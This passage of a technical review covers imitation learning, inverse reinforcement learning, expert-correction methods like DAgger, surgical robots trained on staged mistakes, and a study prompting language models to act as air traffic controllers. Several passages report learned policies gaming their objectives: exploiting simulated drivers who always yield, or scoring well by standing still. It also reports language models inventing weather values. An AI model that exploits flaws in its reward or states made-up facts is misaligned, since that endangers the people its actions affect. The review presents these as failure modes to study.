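Ziebart and colleagues applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles. They described each road segment by features such as its speed limit and number of lanes, and trained on about 1,850 trips. On 7,403 other trips, an average of 78.8% of the predicted route's distance overlapped with the driver's route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and a competing IRL method gave 77.7%. This open-loop test on human experts shows that the inferred preferences help predict routes in the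 same city, but not how well those preferences would work elsewhere.

### Adversarial imitation

Both methods need a list of features, and both have to work out again and again how the learner would behave under new weights. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid the separate search for a reward. They train the policy alongside a second network, the discriminator D, which tries to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. *Imitation Learning*, a survey from 2021, gives the objective as

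min over π, max over D:  E_π [ log D(s, a) ] + E_expert [ log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

with an additional term that favours varied actions. The discriminator learns to output values near 1 for the policy's state-action pairs and near 0 for the expert's. The policy then learns by RL, with log D as the cost of each step, so it earns a better score by behaving in ways that the discriminator takes for the expert's.

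If the policy produces a state-action pair three times as often as the expert does, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 there, which gives the policy a cost of −0.29. For a pair that the expert produces three times as often, it outputs 0.25, and the cost is −1.39. The lower cost moves the policy towards the expert's behaviour. *RAIL* (2017), a paper on risk-averse imitation, explains that this combines inferring the reward and then optimising it into a single problem.

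Ho and Ermon report large improvements over earlier methods that do not use a model of the world. However, training produces a policy rather than a goal. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so every action has the same cost. A designer could not use this cost to retrain the policy for snow.

### What IRL needs besides demonstrations

Unlike behaviour cloning, which needs only the recordings, all three IRL methods also need information about what would happen if the learner acted differently from the expert.

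| Method | What it produces | What it needs besides demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | A policy | Nothing |
| Feature matching | Policies and candidate weights | Features, and a way to find the best policy for any weights |
| Maximum entropy | Reward weights | Features, a model of how actions change the state, and a model of how people choose |
| Adversarial imitation | A policy | Many practice runs, in reality or in a simulator |

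Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) research commonly assumes potentially unlimited interaction with the environment, according to Sun and van der Schaar's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). For a car or a ventilator, this interaction has to take place in a simulator, because early policies make dangerous mistakes. Offline IRL learns only from recorded data, so it cannot try actions that the data lack. It is also subject to the limits that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for all methods that learn only from such data.

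The model of the world can also be wrong or incomplete. Ziebart and colleagues' calculation is exact only if each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, they use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. This is reasonable for choosing streets, but questionable for a pilot who allows for gusts in every decision.

### Helicopters, language models and power grids

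Abbeel and colleagues' autonomous helicopters are the classic success of learning goals from an expert. The human pilot's recorded stick movements were of limited use by themselves, because they corrected gusts and wobbles that would be different on another flight. The team therefore estimated the path the pilot had been aiming for and used a controller to generate the stick movements needed to follow it.

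If each of the five flights strayed independently from that path by about a metre, their average would stray by about 45 centimetres, once the flights had been aligned in time. The controller could then steer back to the path from wherever the wind had pushed the helicopter. The helicopters matched the pilot in real flight, which is stronger evidence than a simulation would give.

However, the inferred goal was only a path for one manoeuvre, and each new manoeuvre needed its own demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng noted in 2004 that rewarding a system for staying close to a demonstrated path works only when following the path is the task, so it would not work on a motorway, where the traffic is different each time. The helicopter results therefore show that an inferred goal can remain useful despite wind and imperfect demonstrations, but not that it transfers to a different task. Abbeel and Ng's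 approach also helped to control a walking four-legged robot.

A prominent recent use of inferred rewards is training language models, some of which people consult about medical and other serious decisions. Sun and van der Schaar treat this as a form of IRL because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or harmless answer. Developers fit a reward model to human data, often people's choices between two answers, and then train the language model to score well on it. IRL has an unusual advantage here because the effect of each action is known exactly. Choosing a word adds that word to the text. Errors can still come from the model of how people choose.

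Engineers who control physical systems have no such exact model, and many still use behaviour cloning, as in the work on simulated power grids that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The ambiguity of rewards has been known since *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good.

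Suppose that every school in a set of recordings has a speed camera, and that drivers slow down there nine times in ten. They may fear the camera or care about the children. In the maximum entropy model, the two weights must add up to 2.2, but the recordings do not determine how to divide them. The difference matters as soon as the council removes the camera:

| Weight on camera | Weight on children | Slows with camera | Slows without camera |
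|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 75% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 90% |

More recordings from schools with cameras would not show whether the expert was reacting to the camera or to the children. An algorithm that prefers small weights would split the weight evenly between the two, and the car would then keep its speed at one school in four. The same ambiguity applies to a cloned policy, which may have learned to react to either one.

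IRL does let the designer intervene conveniently, by choosing the features. If the designer leaves out the camera, IRL puts all the weight on the children, and the car slows at every school as often as the drivers slowed at schools with cameras. The designer may want exactly this, but it comes from the designer's judgement rather than from the recordings.

Changes in how the world works can expose other ambiguities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to move right, it is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward might give +1 for each landing, and another −1 for landing directly to the right and +2 for each diagonal. Both average +1, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the grid stops being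 slippery, the robot always lands directly to the right, which earns +1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. The two rewards then lead to movement in opposite directions.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects all the standard models of choice. After any change in how actions work, however small, some reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly will rank policies as wrongly as possible. This is a worst case, and they describe ways to avoid it. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the action's outcome. The designer must then be sure that the expert's real goal has this form. For example, a driver who minds hitting the kerb, but not steering near it, has a goal that depends on the outcome.

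### Errors in the model of human choice

To infer goals from actions, IRL needs an assumption about how people choose, and different assumptions lead to different inferred goals. Ziebart and colleagues describe a driver with three equally good paths from A to B. One path is separate from the start, while the other two share a road before splitting. The maximum entropy model predicts that the driver takes each path a third of the time. A common alternative treats the driver as choosing one turn at a time, so it predicts 50% for the separate path and 25% for each of the others. If a real driver's choices are split 50–25–25, the turn-by-turn model implies no preference, whereas the maximum entropy model implies that the separate path's reward is higher by ln 2, or about 0.7.

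Some errors of this kind are harmless. If the designer misjudges how randomly people choose, every inferred reward grows or shrinks by the same factor. The 2.2 in the route example might become 4.4, but the safe route would still be better.

Other errors can be serious even when tiny. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens if the designer gets the discount factor slightly wrong. For example, a driver who takes a detour might gain 990 points at once and lose 1,000 one step later. A driver with a discount factor of 0.99 values the detour at 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, and so takes it half the time. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.98 values it at +10. To explain why the driver doesn't take it more often, the learner has to infer a 10-point dislike of the detour that the driver does not have. If the gain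 and loss were both 100 times larger, the falsely inferred dislike would be 1,000 points.

The error therefore depends on the size of the rewards that nearly cancel, and it can be arbitrarily large even when the error in the discount factor is small. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that any error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, at which the two rewards have almost nothing in common. Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so designers can't expect to get the factor exactly right.

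The theorems show what can happen but not how often, and few real tasks contain huge gains and losses that almost cancel. The measure also ignores the overall size of the rewards. If a driver very slightly prefers one of two routes and the learner infers the opposite, this can count as the largest possible error, even though taking the wrong route would barely matter. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of human choice can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

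When the expert is a program, the designer can often look up how it chooses. Having to infer the expert's goals and limits is therefore mostly a problem when learning from people. Success with program experts, as in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, is weak evidence that a method can handle this problem.

### Preference or mistake

Recordings alone aren't enough for a designer to learn people's biases instead of assuming them, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

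Any reward at all can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. For a driver who slows down at schools, these explanations all fit:

- The driver wants to protect children and plans well.
- The driver wants to endanger children and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- The driver wants nothing and slows down out of pure habit.
- The driver's only wish, at every moment, is to do whatever the driver in fact does.

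Watching the person in other environments may not help here, though it helps with many of the ambiguities that Ng and Russell's work raised. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the driver would do in every situation, and even then all four explanations fit.

Scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. By this measure, the habit explanation is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible one, because only two minus signs are needed to turn one into the other. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and they acknowledge that nobody has defined precisely what counts as reasonable.

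Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learning system needs assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. People already share such assumptions, which is why no engineer would conclude that careful drivers want to hurt children. Ordinary behaviour is harder to interpret. Drivers who do 44 km/h on a wide street with a 30 km/h limit may value the time saved, or they may not notice how fast they are going. A car that serves their goals should drive at 44 in the first case and slow down in the second, but the drivers' speed records are the same in both.

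### Learning limits from what experts never do

Some of an expert's goals are better described as limits. With a reward, the system can trade anything against anything else. If it has inferred that driving on the pavement is as bad as ten minutes of delay, it will drive on the pavement to avoid an eleven-minute wait. A constraint rules out such trades. The usual formulation is to find the policy with

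the highest expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ b

where the cost measures unsafe behaviour and b is the amount allowed.

Demonstrations by careful experts contain no forbidden acts, but the absence of an act is hard to interpret. The drivers in a dataset may never have driven on the pavement because it is forbidden, because it would not have saved time, or because they never had the opportunity. Suppose that drivers who felt free to use the pavement would do so on 10% of trips along a congested street. The chance of seeing no case in 100 such trips would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 40,000, so finding none would be strong evidence that the drivers treat the pavement as off limits. If drivers who felt free to use it would do so on only 0.1% of trips, the chance would be about 90%, and finding none would be almost no evidence of a limit.

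An action that experts never take is evidence of a limit only if it would have earned a higher reward than what they did. Inferring limits this way therefore requires an estimate of the reward, and an error in that estimate can create a false limit or hide a real one.

Examples of unsafe behaviour provide more direct evidence. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) combines a small set of runs that achieved the task but were clearly unsafe, such as recordings of drivers running red lights, with a large set of successful runs that range from safe to unsafe. Nobody has to label the dangerous steps or rate the safety of each run in the large set.

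A network learns to give every state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. If C is a run's total discounted cost, the model's probability that an unsafe run is worse than a run from the large set is

p = exp(C_unsafe) / ( exp(C_unsafe) + exp(C_other) )

With totals of 3 and 1, p is 0.88. Training pushes p towards 1, which raises the cost of whatever is more common in the unsafe runs. The large set also contains unsafe runs, so some comparisons will be wrong, but its runs are safer on average.

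The policy then learns from the large set by behaviour cloning, with an added penalty:

loss = −log π(a | s) + α × (predicted long-term cost of the policy's actions)

The weight α rises when the policy's actions appear less safe than the recorded ones. OSIL thus copies the experts' skill and infers only their limits. It needs no simulator, because it learns entirely from recordings.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks. Three required walking or swimming robots to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and the other three required a robot to avoid hazards or collisions. Plain behaviour cloning performed the tasks well but was often unsafe. OSIL was about as safe as a method that had access to the true costs, and the researchers reported an overall advantage of nearly 2.8 times over the best competing method. On one of the walking tasks, most competing methods also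 learned to be safe.

When the team reduced the number of unsafe examples from 50 to 20, 10 and 5 on one of the navigation tasks, performance gradually declined, because the method can only learn about dangers that resemble those in its examples, and fewer examples cover fewer kinds of danger. The method could also pick up a shortcut. If most of the red-light recordings came from night-time cameras, the network might learn to assign a high cost to darkness. And since the constraint applies to the average cost, a policy can satisfy it and still behave dangerously on some runs. Where engineers already know a limit, such as a maximum dose, they can enforce it directly while the system runs.

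### When an inferred goal beats a copied action

IRL has the advantage over behaviour cloning when a change affects how to reach the goal but not the goal itself, and when the system can account for the change. The car in the snow meets both conditions if it can measure the grip. If it still plans to brake at 2.5 m/s², it starts braking at 45 metres and enters the crossing at 34 km/h, just as the cloned policy does. The helicopters also met both conditions, because gusts didn't change the intended path and the controller had a good model of the aircraft.

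If the change will make two goals favour different actions, the demonstrations must also include cases where they did. Otherwise, IRL moves the error from the policy into the reward. This can make the error worse, because a planner searches for whatever actions score best. Abbeel and Ng's middle-lane driver was indifferent to collisions. The learned reward gave collisions a small positive weight, which hardly mattered as long as the lane weights decided everything. On a single-lane road, the lane weights would no longer affect any choice, and the collision weight could start to steer the car towards other vehicles.

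Designers can look for such cases before the system is in use by comparing the behavior that different rewards fitting the recordings would produce in a new situation. In the snow, every plausible reward leads to earlier braking. At the school without a camera, the three weightings give probabilities of slowing down from 50% to 90%, so one recording from such a school is more informative than another thousand from schools with cameras.

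## Expert corrections and practice in simulation

A cloned policy makes more mistakes than the skilled drivers it learned from, so it needs examples of recovery that the drivers' records lack. Engineers can collect these by letting the learner act while an expert corrects it, or by disturbing the expert during demonstrations. They can also generate mistakes by computer, or let the policy practise in a simulator with a reward.

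### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the current policy do the task, and record every observation it meets.
3. Ask the expert for the right action at each of these observations.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
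5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

Under the policy that brakes too gently, the vehicle is still travelling at 37 km/h when it is 15 metres from the crossing. The expert labels that frame with a deceleration of 3.5 m/s², and the next policy trains on this example of a late, hard stop.

In step 2, the expert can also make a share β of the decisions, with β shrinking from round to round. The expert's decisions keep the first, worst policies from filling the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

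With enough data in each round, and after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

where J is the expected total cost of a run of T steps, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the situations from all N rounds. The proof treats each round as a game in which the learner commits to a policy and then finds out how wrong it was in the situations it reached. Retraining on all the data so far brings the average loss over many rounds close to ε_N, and at least one round must be no worse than the average. If no available policy can match the expert in all these situations, ε_N stays high and more rounds won't help.

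Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert, who supplied the correct steering for each recorded image. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly identical. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. Those 15 laps amount to about 50 minutes of driving to label, at about 1,000 images a lap and five images a second.

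In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right against obstacles, a position missing from the expert's demonstrations. DAgger's later rounds included those positions, and its policies learned to get unstuck.

### Why people make poor labellers

DAgger assumes that the expert can name the right action in any situation. The Mario program could do this because it had full access to the game and simulated the results of each action. It is harder for a person who labels a moving car's decisions without controlling it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Interventions* that such people respond late and then overcorrect.

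Suppose the labeller reacts half a second late. At ten frames a second, the first five frames after a pedestrian steps out are labelled "keep going", although braking matters most in those frames. Further labels from the same person repeat the error. Engineers can correct it by shifting all the labels half a second earlier, but only if the delay is constant, and it probably varies when the labeller is tired.

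The larger problem is that the expert's labels record what the car should have done but do not stop it. In the early rounds, a poor policy would therefore approach a real crossing too fast. A simulator removes the danger, but the expert then has to judge speed and distance from a screen.

### Takeovers at the human's discretion

A safer arrangement lets the expert take control when the policy is about to fail and hand it back afterwards. HG-DAgger, an earlier method of this kind, trains the policy only on the actions the expert takes while in control. The policy can therefore learn to recover from a skid without learning to avoid one.

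Spencer and colleagues also use the time when the expert does nothing. Their method learns a score Q(s, a), where a lower score means a better action, and a threshold B separates acceptable actions from bad ones. The penalties are:

- max(0, Q − B) for the learner's actions while the expert leaves it alone, which count as good enough
- max(0, B − Q) for the learner's last actions before a takeover, which count as bad
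- max(0, Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, other action)), summed over the other actions, for each step under the expert's control

On a real one-tenth-scale car, Spencer and colleagues' method learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of a human expert's control, or about one minute. But it only chose among 64 preset short paths, scoring them by a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It therefore had to learn only a handful of weights, whereas a network that drives from camera images has millions. This minute also does not include the time the expert spent watching.

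The method counts any behaviour the supervisor doesn't correct as acceptable. If the supervisor looks away while the car drifts towards a wall, the drift is labelled good enough in training.

Takeovers suit driving because a person can simply grab the wheel. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note in *Expert Intervention Learning* that correcting a robot arm often requires force feedback, and that the corrected path may itself be poor. Even so, USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, describes a robot that learned to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box. It started with a policy that could not do the task, learned only from runs in which a person could take over, and succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds.

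### Takeovers at the system's request

Watching a policy for hours is tiring, so other methods have the system call the expert. Many call when several copies of the policy disagree about what to do. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that disagreement is a poor guide to when the expert is needed. In one of their examples, disagreement stayed low just before a safety violation and rose on a curve that the policy could already handle.

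The AIM method trains a network to predict when an expert would step in. The target value is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for a policy action that differs clearly from it. A further loss passes high values back to earlier steps, so the system can request help before a mistake happens. The expert monitors the first two runs. After that, the system requests help when the predicted value is above the 95th percentile of values from its own driving, and takes back control once its action is close to the expert's. Requests become rarer as the policy improves.

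The team compared methods in a driving simulator, allowing each one 2,000 steps of the expert's attention:

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Steps under expert control | Total steps | Success in new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | System | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | System | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

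The expert succeeded 84% of the time. In a second task, finding a way through four rooms, AIM used 400 expert steps and succeeded in 63% of runs, while Thrifty-DAgger used 2,000 and succeeded in 42%.

These savings depend on how the team counts the expert's attention. HG-DAgger's budget includes every step the expert watches, whereas AIM's includes only the steps on which the expert acts. AIM therefore drove about 5,800 steps that nobody watched. On a public road somebody would have to watch those too, so most of the advantage in expert time would disappear.

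The expert was also a trained program, and Cai and colleagues ran no trials with people. A program takes over instantly, but a person who needs two seconds to look up and grasp the situation will travel 30 metres in that time at 15 m/s.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, base the request on predicted danger. Several learned models of the world forecast the next few steps, and the system combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the models' uncertainty into one risk score. It hands over control when the score passes a threshold, which falls when recent predictions have been wrong. If the threshold were 0.6 in familiar traffic and 0.2 in unfamiliar traffic, a score of 0.4 would trigger a handover only in unfamiliar traffic. The team reports fewer safety violations in simulation and good results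 with a small ground robot. The "expert" was a person, a set of rules or another trained policy, depending on the experiment.

### Disturbances and synthetic mistakes

The expert can also stay in control throughout while a computer disturbs the actions, as in the noisy demonstrations that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

The disturbance should resemble the learner's own errors. In 2017, Michael Laskey and colleagues proposed training a policy, measuring how far its actions differ from the expert's, and setting the size of the noise to match. How long each disturbance lasts also matters. If the computer weakened the braking at the crossing by 0.5 m/s² for six seconds and the driver did not respond, the car would end up 11 km/h too fast. Noise of the same typical size that changed at random every tenth of a second would mostly cancel out, leaving the speed wrong by about 1.4 km/h.

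Engineers who cannot push a real car off course can alter the recordings instead, as Pomerleau did with his shifted images. Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale, then at Waymo, did this in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) after finding that 30 million examples were not enough for plain behaviour cloning. In the recordings, they moved the car off its path and computed a smooth return. Some altered examples ended with the car colliding or leaving the road, so the team added penalties for both to the imitation loss.

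Altered recordings take none of the expert's time and put nobody at risk, but the other vehicles in them don't react to the car's changed position.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

With RL, a policy can practise recovering without an expert to copy. Waymo researchers tested this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving and added a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the hardest simulated scenarios, it failed 38% less often than a policy trained by imitation alone.

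Imitation gives RL a reasonable starting point, but RL training can undo what the policy learned from people. Lian and colleagues call this policy drift and warn that the result can be worse than the original policy. Some methods keep an imitation loss during RL or alternate between the two, but the objectives can still conflict because they update the same network. PaIR-Drive therefore trains two networks separately, one to imitate and one to improve a given path.

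The second network proposes variants of a path, such as further left or slower, and a simulator scores each one. Training then uses the relative score

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For four variants with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the relative scores are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. If every variant crashes and earns zero, there is nothing to learn from, which is one reason to start from a human path.

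On NAVSIM's older measure, PaIR-Drive scored 91.2 out of 100, while the human drivers in the recordings scored 94.7. RL can improve on individual human paths, as it did for the low-scoring drivers, but the whole system still scores below the average driver on this test.

RL also brings back the reward function, which demonstrations were supposed to make unnecessary. The older NAVSIM measure shows what such a function has to settle:

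score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

If either of the first two factors is zero, the whole score is zero. Under the weights, which were set without asking passengers, losing half the marks for comfort lowers the score as much as losing a fifth of the marks for progress. A car that stands still can score 7/12, or 58%, if it gets full marks for everything except progress. The formula also has no term for traffic lights, which the newer measure adds. A policy trained on the older measure would have a reason to stop at a red light only if crossing traffic made a collision likely.

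Hu and colleagues give every safety violation the same large negative value, so that no run with a violation can score better than a safe one. This prevents the policy from causing a crash to gain speed. But when some violation is unavoidable, the scoring does not favor the milder one.

A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator. If simulated drivers always give way, a policy trained with RL will learn to cut in front of them, because this lets it make progress without a penalty.

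The costs of these methods fall in different places:

| Method | Expert time | Simulator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | A label for every step | Optional, but much safer | A poor policy is in control |
| Takeovers by the expert | Constant watching, little driving | Optional | The expert reacts too late |
| Takeovers on request | Low, if nobody has to watch | Needed for unwatched practice | The system fails to call, or calls too late |
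| Disturbed demonstrations | Much the same as ordinary demonstrations | None | The disturbance itself causes an accident |
| Synthetic mistakes | None | A program that computes the way back | The computed correction is wrong |
| RL after imitation | None after the demonstrations | Must be accurate, including other people's reactions | The policy exploits a flaw in the reward or simulator |

### A surgical robot that learned from staged mistakes

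Surgical teams can stage mistakes on animal organs without endangering a patient. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to carry out part of a gallbladder removal, placing three clips on each of two tubes and cutting each tube between the clips. The team divided this procedure into 17 tasks.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consists of about 13,200 normal demonstrations and 5,200 recoveries, some 20 hours in total, recorded on organs from 34 pigs. For each recovery, the demonstrator deliberately misplaced an instrument and then completed the task from there. The team practised with clips that did not lock and scissors that did not fully close so that they could reuse each organ.

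The demonstrators were two research assistants trained by a surgical resident, and one of them made 93% of the normal demonstrations. This probably made the data more consistent, but the robot did not learn from experienced surgeons. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, so the recordings lack cases where a surgeon's judgement would matter most.

The robot uses two networks, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. Every three seconds, the first network processes recent camera images, selects the next task, and determines whether a correction is needed and, if so, which one. The second network turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), gives "move the left gripper closer to me" as an example of a correction.

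The team also fine-tuned the first network with spoken-style corrections while the robot was running, a form of DAgger in which the label is a phrase. This is easier for a person than standard DAgger. They can see that the gripper is too far away without knowing exactly how each joint should move, and a half-second delay matters less when the instruction covers the next few seconds.

The robot completed all 17 tasks on eight new gallbladders without human corrections, though people loaded the clips and changed the instruments. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself an average of six times per procedure. If errors occurred independently at that rate and each one ended the run, a robot that could not recover would have finished about one run in 400. Some of the errors were surely harmless, but the estimate gives an idea of how much a long procedure depends on recovery.

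Eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, and the organs did not bleed or move with breathing. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could take over at any time.

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) moved on to live animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. A robot trained on these demonstrations completed the operation on three of four other rabbits, a result compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. The surgeon had to tell the robot when to start each new phase, because the network for recognising phases failed with the endoscope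 used in these operations. The electric cutting tool worked only if the robot's request to use it passed five checks, one of which the operator controlled.

The team used a simulator to choose the policy's design but not to train it, because skills learned on simulated soft tissue often fail on real tissue. They compared 31 designs in simulated operations and found that those with lower open-loop error tended to be less safe. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses a different kind of simulator, a network that generates video of what the robot's actions would do. Its evaluators ran each gallbladder trial three times and took the majority verdict. They also had to judge whether each physically impossible event in the video came from a bad action or from the simulator.

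Dead tissue may also be an imperfect substitute. In a study of one procedure, Yee and colleagues had 533 recordings from rabbit cadavers, but training on them first did not change any of their decisions about the operations on live animals.

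## Prompting a language model compared with training on demonstrations

Recording experts, correcting a learner and building simulators all take time. Prompting a large language model might avoid this work, because its training text already includes descriptions of driving, aviation radio and drug dosing. Someone can describe the job in a prompt and have a policy within minutes. Testing is still needed to establish how well such a policy does the job, and whether a few demonstrations in the prompt can replace thousands in training.

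### Four ways to give a language model a task

A language model can serve as a policy π_θ(a | o, c), where c is everything in the prompt besides the current observation o. Prompting changes c, and fine-tuning changes the weights θ.

For the pedestrian crossing, an instruction might be "stop before the line and brake gently". With in-context imitation, an engineer would also include the speeds, distances and braking of a few recorded drivers in the prompt. Fine-tuning would continue the model's training on thousands of such records. The engineer could also ask the model to write a controller, such as a short program that brakes at v²/(2d), where v is the speed and d is the distance to the line. At 15 m/s and 45 metres, the braking is 2.5 m/s². The car then runs the program without calling the language model.

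| Approach | What changes | Sources of knowledge about the task | What chooses the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | The prompt | Earlier training and whoever writes the instructions | The language model |
| In-context imitation | The prompt | Earlier training and the demonstrations in the prompt | The language model |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Earlier training and the new training demonstrations | The language model |
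| Written controller | A separate program | Earlier training, a description of the task and often test runs | The program |

Earlier training contributes to all four, usually by an unknown amount. A model that does well after one example may have been trained on thousands of similar ones, so the number of demonstrations in the prompt understates how much data its behaviour depends on.

### Air traffic control from a prompt

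*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, August 2026) compared language models with human controllers, using instructions and in-context imitation. The researchers transcribed the radio traffic of a small Cessna on a tour of San Francisco Bay, which has 36 turns, each with a message from the pilot and a controller's reply. Nine language models then received the pilot's messages one at a time and wrote the controller's replies.

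The team wrote five prompts of increasing strictness. The first only assigned the role and asked for concise standard phrases. The second added local details such as the runway and radio frequencies, and the third added priorities, with safety first. The fourth imposed strict rules, including a list of permitted frequencies, and the fifth added more examples and prohibitions. Many of the rules in the last two came from a pilot who had reviewed the models' mistakes under the first three. All five prompts included the same guide to radio style.

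Each prompt was run with and without a 49-turn worked transcript of a different flight. The conversation history contained either the model's own earlier replies or the real controller's. With three runs of every combination, this made 9 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 540 conversations.

The team measured how closely the model's replies resembled the real ones mainly with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. If the controller said "contact tower one two zero point two" and the model wrote "contact tower one two one point two", six of the seven words would match and the score would be 0.86, even though the pilot would tune to the wrong frequency.

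A second language model, GPT-5.5, therefore rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and safety. The worked transcript raised the average ROUGE-L score by 0.016 and helped eight of the nine models. It raised the overall rating by only 0.036 and helped five models, a result that could easily be due to chance. The models apparently learned from the transcript how controllers talk, but not how to choose the instruction the aircraft needed.

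GPT-5.5 also rated the models' replies higher for style than for substance. The models averaged about 4.1 for handling callsigns and for conciseness, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 2.86 for correctness. A human expert who rated 180 of the replies gave a higher average for correctness, 3.79 compared with GPT-5.5's 2.89, but still rated correctness lowest. The expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings, which may have made the expert's ratings closer to them. GPT-5.5 rated only the replies that most resembled the real ones, so its averages probably overstate the models' performance.

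### Longer rules and the model's own mistakes

The stricter prompts did not help. These are the average ROUGE-L scores when the prompt included the worked transcript:

| Prompt | History with the model's own replies | History with the real replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Role only | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 2. Local details | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| 3. Priorities | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| 4. Strict rules | 0.216 | 0.238 |
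| 5. More rules and examples | 0.159 | 0.224 |

Most of the fifth prompt's penalty disappeared when the history contained the real replies instead of the model's own. Under that prompt, models tended to answer "Roger" to messages that called for an instruction. Each "Roger" then became part of the conversation and made the next one more likely, much as a steering error puts a car in a position where further errors are more likely. In one run, the model answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to end radar service and hand the aircraft over to Hayward. Given the real history, it named the right facility and frequency.

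The test measures only part of this effect, because the pilot's messages came from a fixed transcript. A real pilot would question a strange instruction or, worse, follow it.

But the real history lowered the score for avoiding invented facts from 2.9 to 2.4, because the real controllers had read out winds and pressure settings, and the models began to do the same with made-up values. The controllers could draw on radar, weather reports and knowledge of other traffic, all of which were hidden from the models, which had only the prompt and the radio messages. A human with the same information would also have struggled to give correct instructions. The low correctness scores therefore reflect missing information as well as poor judgement, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that further progress depends more on supplying live operational data than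 on better instructions.

In all 540 conversations, the models replied to the same 36 messages. The results are good evidence of how models and prompts differ on this flight, but not of how results would vary with other airports, heavier traffic or an emergency. The recorded reply is also only one of several that might have been right. The newest models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were older than the model that rated them, so the scores do not show what later models can do. The experiment had no policy trained on controllers' recordings, so it does not compare prompting with training.

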